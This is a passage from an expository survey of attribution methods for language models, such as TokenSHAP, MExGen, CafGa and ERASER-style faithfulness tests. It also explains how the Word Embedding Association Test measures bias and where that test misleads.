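All the methods above keep the original answer and measure how likely it is. TokenSHAP, from Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, instead asks the model for a new answer to each shortened prompt. The value function is the similarity between the new answer and the original:

$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(\text{TF-IDF}(r(S)),\ \text{TF-IDF}(r(N))\bigr),$$

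where $r(S)$ is the answer to a prompt that contains only the tokens in $S$. TF-IDF turns a text into a vector of word counts, with extra weight on words that are rare in the collection. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a request for code that contains the word "sort". If the model no longer proposes any sorting when that word is missing, "sort" gets a high score.

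The program removes each token by itself, then tries a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity of the answers when the token was present minus the average when it was absent, rescaled at the end. The program works with closed models because it needs only the text of the answers. But the model has to generate a complete answer for each combination, whereas it can score an existing answer in a single pass.

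Despite TokenSHAP's name, this difference of averages is not a Shapley value. If the program tried every combination, it would give the Banzhaf value, another index from game theory, which weights all combinations equally. Suppose the similarity is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, but TokenSHAP's formula gives 0.25 before rescaling, for a total of 0.75. Rescaling can bring the total to 1, but the values are still not calculated with Shapley's weights.

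A larger problem is that similar wording doesn't guarantee similar content. A token that changes the output from "The applicant is qualified" to "The applicant is not qualified" could get a low score, because the two sentences share most of their words. Changing "Yes" to "Certainly" affects only the tone, but the token responsible could get a high score because the two outputs have no words in common. Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest better measures of meaning as future work.

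The main TokenSHAP experiment inserted random words into prompts and tested whether they scored lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for ratings by Llama 3, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap may come from noise or the experiment's setup. The paper's abstract also claims better agreement with human judgments, but the experiments include no human ratings.

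In a second experiment, testing random combinations of tokens gave better estimates than removing one token at a time only when the program tried at least 40% of all combinations. For a 20-token prompt, that would mean generating about 420,000 answers.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Shapley's axioms assume that each set of players has one fixed value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold when that value varies.

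Suppose the features are two symptoms, fever and cough, and the value is the similarity between the new diagnosis and the original one. The calculation uses the value for fever alone twice, first for the effect of adding fever to an empty prompt and again for the effect of adding cough to fever. The two uses have weights of one half and opposite signs, so they should cancel when the scores are summed. But if the model answers "flu" the first time and "a cold" the second, the similarities might be 1.0 and 0.6, and the scores would then sum to 0.2 more than they should.

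Naudot and colleagues compare four ways of calculating the scores. The last column gives the number of answers needed for ten features.

| Method | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Store and reuse one answer per combination | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Vary only three neighbouring features at a time | No | No | Yes | About 64 |
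| Remove one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The "yes" for the dummy axiom in the first row rests on a proof by Naudot and colleagues that a feature gets a score of zero if adding it never changes the observed value. That condition usually fails when the program generates new answers every time, because the values vary even if the model ignores the feature. An irrelevant symptom will therefore tend to get a small nonzero score by chance, although its score would average zero over many repetitions.

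Storing the answers restores the axioms by treating one random answer as if it were the only possible one. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model seem less random than it is. Storing the average value of several answers for each combination would also satisfy the axioms and would reduce the noise, but it would require generating several times as many answers.

The llmSHAP experiment used lists of four to ten symptoms and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The method that reused stored answers agreed most consistently with the one that generated new answers, while removing one symptom at a time gave less stable results. These results show how well the methods that need less computation approximate the one that generates new answers, but not whether any of the methods identifies the symptoms that drove the diagnosis.

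### Long documents

Computing time is a bigger problem when the prompt contains whole documents. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, found that standard Shapley estimates for a question about ten documents took 12 to 20 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the model. They reduced this to between ten minutes and about an hour. Their program scores the documents first, then scores individual words only in the documents that matter. It also saves time by checking, in one step, whether the model would repeat an answer it gave to an earlier version of the prompt.

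*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which also works from large units to small ones. Its input is a document, a task such as answering a question, and the model's answer. In one example, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston" to a question about Beyoncé's birthplace. MExGen scores whole sentences in the document, splits the important ones into phrases or words, and scores those. The output combines sentence scores with finer scores for the parts that seem to matter most.

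MExGen uses a function called a scalarizer to turn each new answer into a number. If the model provides probabilities, the scalarizer can average the log probabilities of the original answer's tokens. Otherwise, it can measure how similar in meaning the new answer is to the original. The choice affects the result: in two of the experiments, the rank correlation between scores based on log probability and those based on text alone was only 0.43 to 0.58.

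MExGen can use three attribution methods. One removes a single unit at a time, another is a version of LIME, and the third is a version of SHAP that removes only a few neighbouring units together. For all three, the number of model runs grows linearly with the number of units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested them by removing the highest-scored text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. All three did better than Partition SHAP on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3 on questions about short passages, MExGen's version of SHAP scored 57.0 and Partition SHAP scored 38.5.

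Removing one unit at a time scored 54.9 in the same test and was never more than 2.1 points behind the SHAP version. Most of MExGen's advantage therefore probably comes from choosing sensible units and staying close to the original text, not from Shapley's averaging.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations better showed how a model had produced its summary. Of them, 57% chose scores based on similarity of meaning and 35% chose scores based on log probability. These answers are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

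Methods with access to a model's internal calculations can be much faster. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks all the chosen prompt tokens at once and measures the change in the log probability of the original response. It then works backwards through the network, dividing the change among the tokens. When two quantities inside attention change together, it splits their joint effect equally, as Shapley's rule would for two players. The token scores add up to the total change, a property called completeness, but they are not Shapley values of the whole model. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, it beat six other methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that deleted the highest-scored tokens.

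### Words, phrases or sentences

Larger units save time, but they also change how SHAP divides the credit, as grouping "law" with "degree" did. For example, a model might advise a customer who refuses raw meat against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, but only when the input includes both the customer's preference and the restaurant's menu. If the preference and the menu are one unit each, each gets half the credit. If the menu is split into "steak tartare" and "only dish", and the model's advice depends on both, the preference gets only a third.

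This case comes from *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), though the shares of credit are invented. CafGa is a tool that lets users mark the units and then estimates their scores with KernelSHAP. It collects ten answers to each shortened prompt, and the prompt's value is the proportion of answers that contain a chosen word, such as "no". With 20 units, the SHAP library's usual limit would allow 2,088 shortened prompts, or 20,880 answers, so the interactive version draws only as many samples as it can process in a reasonable time.

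In the restaurant example, scoring whole sentences showed that two sentences mattered, but not whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", these got high scores, and a fidelity measure that removes and restores the highest-scored text rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is somewhat circular, since both the explanation and the test rely on removing text.

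In a user study, ten people used CafGa to create explanations for tasks such as judging reviews and answering questions that require several facts. Four machine-learning experts then compared these explanations with automatic ones from MExGen and Partition SHAP, choosing the one that best informed them about the model's reasoning and correctness. They chose the explanations with human-made units 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and Partition SHAP's 8%. On questions that require several facts, they chose those with human-made units 75% of the time.

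These percentages are imprecise because there were only four judges. The study measured how helpful the explanations seemed, and people may choose units that fit their own idea of how the model should reason. In the restaurant example, a user who expects "only dish" to affect the output will mark that phrase and can then see its score. A phrase that influenced the model for an unexpected reason may be part of a larger unit and not get its own score.

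Even automatic methods sometimes work better with larger units. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of conversations with AI agents, compared words with sentences as units. A method that averages attention weights worked better on sentences, probably because attention often concentrates on punctuation and other uninformative tokens. Another method, AttnTrace, worked better on words but needed far more model runs, so the researchers used sentences throughout their main experiments.

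## Experimental tests of attribution scores

Attribution scores are difficult to test because nobody knows what drove a transformer's output, so there is no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers use indirect tests instead. They remove the highest-scored tokens, compare attribution methods with one another, or apply the methods to models that had nothing to learn. They also change values inside the network, or train a model on data in which they planted a cue.

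### Removing the highest-scored tokens

Several experiments in the earlier sections deleted high-scoring text and measured how much the output changed. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two widely used measures of this kind. Let $r$ be the tokens that an explanation selects from a text $x$, and let $p$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. Then

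$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected tokens. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model loses confidence without those tokens. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that the selected tokens alone are enough for the prediction. If a method gives scores instead of a selection, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

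The three screening models that reacted to "unqualified" and "unlicensed" show how the measures work. Suppose only these two words in the application matter, and an explanation selects just "unqualified".

| Model | Rejection probability, full text | Without "unqualified" | With only "unqualified" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
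| Either is enough | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

When either word is enough, an explanation that selects only one has perfect sufficiency but no comprehensiveness. An explanation that selects both has a comprehensiveness of 0.27 and a perfect sufficiency score of 0 for all three models. The measures can therefore be used to check whether an explanation has found the right words, but not whether it describes how the model combines them.

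DeYoung and colleagues used the measures to compare attention weights, gradients, LIME and random scores. For film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for LIME, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. By these measures, LIME was more faithful than attention, but attention was more plausible, meaning that it agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence.

Comprehensiveness is less useful for comparing models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the highest and lowest values an explanation can reach depend on the model. In the table above, no single word can score more than 0 for the second model, while either word scores 0.27 for the third. A lower value may therefore be due more to the model than to the explanation. The paper proposes rescaling each result by the model's limits, which take a lot of computation to find.

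A developer can also raise the scores without improving any explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) combined a BERT classifier with a second model that recognises whether a text is complete, contains only the tokens selected by the explanation, or lacks them. For complete texts, the combined system returns the original prediction. For the others, it returns the confidence that gives the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews barely changed. Random explanations reached 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME had scored on the unmodified classifier.

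The experiment confirms that the measures depend on how a model treats fragments. It gives no reason to think ordinary results are inflated, because nobody would build such a system by accident. The measures are most informative for comparing several methods on one model that nobody has optimised for the test.

How well attribution methods identify important tokens depends on the type of text. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that its method identified crucial tokens best. The competing methods did much worse on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment, than on questions about facts. A method's ranking of tokens is also less stable when many of them matter. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its method did slightly worse in tests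 that add tokens back in order of importance. This method gives substantial scores to more words than other methods do, so a little noise is enough to swap their order.

### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree about which tokens matter. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that contains the word "eastwood". For the same BERT model, one gradient method gives this word the highest score in the sentence, LIME gives it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects the model of relying on actors' names could find evidence for or against this in the example, depending on the method.

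Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 people who work with such methods. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods are not directly comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their direction. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on a news article classifier that used an LSTM, an older type of network. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 highest-scored words had the same rank in both lists.

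In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) found that methods agreed even less on a transformer (DistilBERT) than on an LSTM. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods put every pair of tokens in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. The methods they compared included two fast approximations of SHAP, one based on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT.

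| | LIME | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP based on Integrated Gradients | 0.09–0.24 | 0.39–0.55 | 0.05–0.23 |
| SHAP based on DeepLIFT | 0.01–0.12 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.45–0.60 |

The ranges cover five datasets. A value of 0.1 means that two methods put only 55% of the pairs in the same order. Each version of SHAP agreed mainly with the method it was built from. Much of the agreement therefore reflects shared calculations and is not independent confirmation.

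Disagreement between two methods does not prove that either is wrong, because they can measure different things, as SHAP and LIME did for "not good". Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by their correlation with other methods. They suggest asking people whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. That would test plausibility, so it could not replace the test they reject.

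Models can also give the same answers while relying on different parts of the text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this by asking models yes-or-no questions about short passages and deleting one sentence or word at a time. Every pair of models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. Median agreement about sentences was 0.45, where 1 is perfect, and agreement about single words was 0.17. It is therefore risky to explain a closed model such as GPT-5 with scores computed for an open model that gives similar answers.

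### Models trained on random labels

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, examined what the attribution methods produce when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated texts of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas, and gave each text one of two labels at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on 8,000 of these texts, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new texts.

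Kamp and colleagues recorded which token scored highest in each of 1,000 test texts under six methods: Partition SHAP, LIME, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and versions of the two gradient methods that multiply the result by the input. With no positional bias, the top token would fall on each of the 20 positions about 5% of the time.

Instead, each method favoured some positions. Kamp and colleagues measured this bias as a distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). The results for the sequences of full stops and commas were as follows.

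| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Plain gradients | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Plain gradients gave the highest score to a token near the start of the text especially often. Certain tokens also received the highest score more often than others. With ModernBERT, for example, Integrated Gradients ranked full stops first more often than commas. The patterns varied with the random seed by more than chance alone would explain for every combination of model, method and dataset.

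Some of these scores may still be right. A model that has learned nothing useful still computes some function of its input, and its starting weights may make it more sensitive to the first few tokens. An accurate method would then give those tokens higher scores. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the bias of the model with that of the method. Differences between methods on the same model must come from the methods, though some of them may reflect different definitions of importance. The safest conclusion is that a regular pattern in the scores is not evidence that the model has learned a pattern from the data. For example, if the first line of every job application got the top score, a recruiter could not infer that past hiring decisions had depended on that line.

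Kamp and colleagues also calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency (the definitions are swapped in their prose but not in their formulas). All the values, including those for the strongly biased plain gradients, lay between −0.07 and 0.01. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measures cannot detect bias in a model that has not learned its task. However, they describe the measures as changes in the probability of the correct label, and the labels here were random. Increases in that probability for some texts would tend to cancel decreases for others, so the averages would be near zero even if removing a token had a large effect on each text.

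They then trained the models on a learnable task, recognising whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible sentence orders. If position made no difference, the top token would come equally often from the first, middle and last sentence. The models were almost always right, and the position biases were mostly small. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP. These values are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because there are three positions instead of 20. Many of the top tokens now made sense. For BERT, LIME's top tokens were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken".

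### Changing features inside GPT-2

A more direct test is to change something inside the network and compare the effect with the attribution scores. Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention in advance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) applies this test to SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

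The players scored in this experiment were features from a sparse autoencoder, not tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is trained to reproduce each vector accurately with as few directions as possible. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to something recognisable, such as praise. The dictionary here had 32,768 features for vectors from GPT-2's seventh layer. Madsen and colleagues warn that the model does not uniquely determine such features, because autoencoders trained with different random seeds produce different sets.

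Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes (small classifiers) to predict the sentiment of a film review from the features at its last token. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, was right 74% of the time. SHAP then divided the probe's output among the features. To measure each feature's real effect, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

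SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another on the neural probe, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects of 116 features.

| Probe | Scores (averaged over reviews) | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
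| Neural | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

Only correlations of 0.26 or more are statistically significant. Repeated tests with random samples of 20 features found no reliable correlations. This supports the suspicion that methods can agree with one another without correctly identifying which features affect the model's output.

But SHAP is not necessarily the problem, because its scores explain the probe and the interventions measure GPT-2. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses when it predicts the next word. The program calculated the linear probe's Shapley values exactly, so they were correct for that probe.

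For the linear probe, the poor results on direction are also easy to explain, because a feature's SHAP scores average to about zero across reviews. A feature's score in one review is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value in the baseline reviews. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 1 in a quarter of all reviews, and is otherwise 0. It scores 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 where it is active and 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5 where it is not. These scores average to zero over all reviews, even though the feature always pushes the probe towards "positive". In practice the average will differ slightly from zero by chance, so its sign means little. The weights keep the sign, which may be why they predicted direction better.

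Scores for single reviews avoid this cancellation, but they predicted the direction of the effect only weakly. When Xie and Al-Moubayed considered only features that were active in a given review, the correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. Averaging did not make the scores worse at predicting the size of the effect, and with the neural probe it raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.37.

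In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They either added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then tested whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that the edit had changed, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

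The AUROC was 0.792 for added sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment, even though GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

SHAP has a related limitation when the players are tokens, because it can only score tokens that are present. If the screening model rejects an applicant because she never mentions a law degree, no token in her application corresponds to that reason, but SHAP will still divide the whole output among the words she wrote.

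### Planting the answer in advance

Researchers can get closer to a correct answer by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. Sarpong and Commey point out that this provides a known standard for what the model relies on, which passages marked by people cannot. Bastings and colleagues developed such a test for text classifiers. They took a dataset such as film reviews, copied some of the texts, inserted special tokens into the copies and let those tokens determine the label. The enlarged dataset had 20% more texts than the original. They used three kinds of rule, or shortcut:

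- a single token determines the label;
- a token determines the label only if another special token is also present;
- two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

On new texts containing the shortcut, the trained BERT models were right at least 99.7% of the time, which showed that they had learned the rule. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. A faithful method should therefore rank the special tokens highest.

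The table shows precision for BERT, which is the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. For rules with two tokens, Bastings and colleagues counted the top two. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of vector | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 runs | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
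| Integrated Gradients, mask as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient, mean of vector | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |

The first row shows the strongest positive result in these tests. The method scores each token by calculating how fast the output changes with each component of the token's embedding, then taking the length of the resulting vector. It requires one backward pass through the network, and it found nearly all the planted tokens, even when the rule depended on two tokens together.

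However, the result is sensitive to details. The last row uses the same gradients but averages their components, so positive and negative components cancel. More than half of its top-ranked tokens are wrong. When Integrated Gradients used BERT's padding token as its baseline instead of the mask, its precision on ordered pairs fell to between 0.14 and 0.27. On an LSTM, the length of the gradient identified only about half of the tokens in two-token rules. The length also has no sign, so it can show that a token matters but not which class it supports.

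Plain gradients also had the strongest position bias in the experiment with random labels. This is compatible with their good result in the experiment with a strong cue, because BERT had learned an almost perfect rule there and nothing from the random labels. Even if a method does well with a strong cue, its top token may be meaningless when there is no such cue.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) provides some evidence on SHAP, which Bastings and colleagues did not test. It used BERT models that predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews. In 100 reviews with planted words that were linked to high ratings in the training data, SHAP's average scores for these words had the right sign, with large positive values for the highest rating and large negative values for the lowest. The scores were smaller when the link in the training data was weaker. These averages do not show how often the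 planted words ranked first in individual reviews.

Real shortcuts are usually less consistent than a special token that always indicates the correct label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews. They placed one name in a few positive training reviews and another in a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the data in total, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the "negative" name replaced the original one in positive reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. The model therefore relied heavily on the names but still used the rest of the review.

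They then compared the scores of the "negative" name with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME and a new method by Eshuijs and colleagues both separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. The new method searches for attention heads that push the output directly towards one label and traces their effect back to the tokens. It needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6, which is good evidence that those heads carried the effect. But the comparison showed only whether a planted name outscored a random one. A developer who doesn't know what to look for needs the name to stand out from every other word in the review.

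Attribution methods did well when the model had clearly learned a cue and the cue appeared in the text as one or two tokens. Their scores were much less informative when the sentiment was spread over many words, when the relevant word was missing, or when the model had learned nothing. No method did well in every test, so a method's general reputation is a poor guide. A firm that suspects its screening model of relying on college names could plant an invented college in a copy of the training data, retrain the model and see which method finds it. The firm would then have reason to trust that method's scores for college names in that type of model, but not for cues it has not tested.

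## How the Word Embedding Association Test works and where it misleads

The Word Embedding Association Test, the usual test of whether a model's vectors tie women's names to domestic words, grew out of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In one round of the IAT, participants give one response to flowers and pleasant words, and another to insects and unpleasant words, as fast as they can. A later round pairs flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. People respond much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words. As Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan explain in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), psychologists take the faster pairing as a sign that people link the two ideas.

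The effect size is the difference between the average log response times, divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For flowers and insects, the effect size among 32 participants was 1.35.

### From response times to cosines

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) ran the Word Embedding Association Test, their adaptation of the Implicit Association Test. They used GloVe, a ready-made set of static embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Comparing two single words is noisy because most words have several meanings, so the researchers represented each concept with a small set of words.

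WEAT takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of one word $w$ is its average cosine with the words in $A$ minus its average cosine with those in $B$:

$$s(w) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b).$$

If "John" has an average cosine of 0.25 with career words and 0.15 with family words, its association is 0.10. The test statistic adds up the associations in each target set and subtracts:

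$$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y).$$

The effect size is the difference between the two sets' mean associations, $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the associations of all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}.$$

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce the result. The program pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way and recalculates $S$ for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a higher $S$ than the real one. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits, so if men's and women's names did not differ in their associations, the real split would rarely have one of the highest values of $S$.

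### The original results

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests with word lists from earlier studies, mostly IATs. They repeated the tests on word2vec, another set of static embeddings, trained on Google News. Eight of the ten tests can be compared with a human IAT.

| Target words | Attribute words | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
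| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Men's, women's names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
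| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All ten GloVe results were statistically significant, as were all the word2vec results except the last. The other two tests used names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

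Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the columns to conclude that GloVe links women with family more strongly than people do. The IAT's standard deviation describes variation in response times, whereas WEAT's describes variation between words, and GloVe's vectors come from the combined writing of an unknown population.

They also calculated how much closer the vectors for 50 occupations lay to female words than to male ones, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. This is strong evidence that differences in cosine contain information about the text and the society it describes, but it doesn't show that WEAT's effect size summarizes those differences well.

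### What the effect size measures

Suppose two men's names have associations with career words of 0.10 and 0.06, and two women's names have −0.02 and 0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0, so they differ by 0.08. The standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.045, and the effect size is 0.08/0.045, or about 1.79. (This divides the squared deviations by the number of words. Some software divides by one less, which gives 1.55.)

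If we divide every association by 100, the means differ by 0.0008 and the standard deviation is 0.00045, so the effect size is still 1.79. The p-value doesn't change either, because every split keeps its rank. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate relative to the spread of the words, not how strong the association is in absolute terms.

One can see what it does depend on by splitting the variance of the associations into two parts. If $D$ is the difference between the means and $W$ is the average variance within the two sets, then for sets of equal size

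$$d = \frac{D}{\sqrt{W + D^2/4}}.$$

In the example, $D$ is 0.08 and $W$ is 0.0004. The effect size can change even if the means still differ by 0.08. If both men's names had an association of 0.08 and both women's names had 0, $W$ would be zero and the effect size would be 2. If the men's names had associations of 0.18 and −0.02 and the women's names 0.10 and −0.10, the effect size would be 0.74.

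*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the effect size lies between −2 and 2 and reaches those limits only if all the words in each set have the same association. The usual thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come from a measure without an upper limit, so they are a poor guide here.

In real word vectors, a large effect size can come from a small difference in association. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) lists the average cosines behind the ten GloVe tests. In the test of names with career and family words, the mean associations differ by about 0.16. In the test of maths and arts words with male and female terms, they differ by about 0.02. Maths words have an average cosine of 0.10 with male terms and 0.09 with female terms, while arts words have 0.23 and 0.24. The first difference is roughly eight times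 the second, but its effect size is less than twice as large (1.81 compared with 1.05).

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also make associations hard to compare across models. Schröder and colleagues show that the largest association any word can have depends on how far apart the two attribute sets lie in the model, so the same raw association might be near the maximum in one model and well below it in another. The division puts every model on the same scale, from −2 to 2, but it discards the size of the association.

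### Word frequency

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that WEAT can show a bias in a neutral word merely because one attribute word is more common than the other. The proof covers word2vec's main training method, which in effect compresses a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than by chance. They call a word neutral with respect to "he" and "she" if its entries for the two are equal. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly and meet a further assumption about their geometry, a neutral word's vector has the same dot product with the vectors for "he" and "she".

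WEAT uses cosines, however, which also divide by the lengths of the vectors:

$$\cos(w,x) - \cos(w,y) = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert}\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert} - \frac{w \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert}\right).$$

Earlier work had found that a vector's squared length changes linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If $x$ and $y$ are not equally common, their vectors have different lengths, so equal nonzero dot products give unequal cosines. Suppose the vectors for "door", "he" and "she" have lengths 4, 5 and 4, and "door" has a dot product of 2 with both "he" and "she". Its cosines are 2/20 = 0.10 with "he" and 2/16 = 0.125 with "she", so a neutral word leans towards "she" by 0.025. If the equal dot products were negative, it would lean towards "he".

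When WEAT subtracts one set of target words from the other, any lean that all the words share cancels. But each word's lean depends on its dot product with the pronouns. If "curtain" is equally neutral, with a vector of the same length and a dot product of 1 with both pronouns, it leans by only 0.0125, so the difference between the two words does not cancel. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proof supports the weaker claim that unequal frequencies distort the result, because the distortion could also hide part of a word's real bias.

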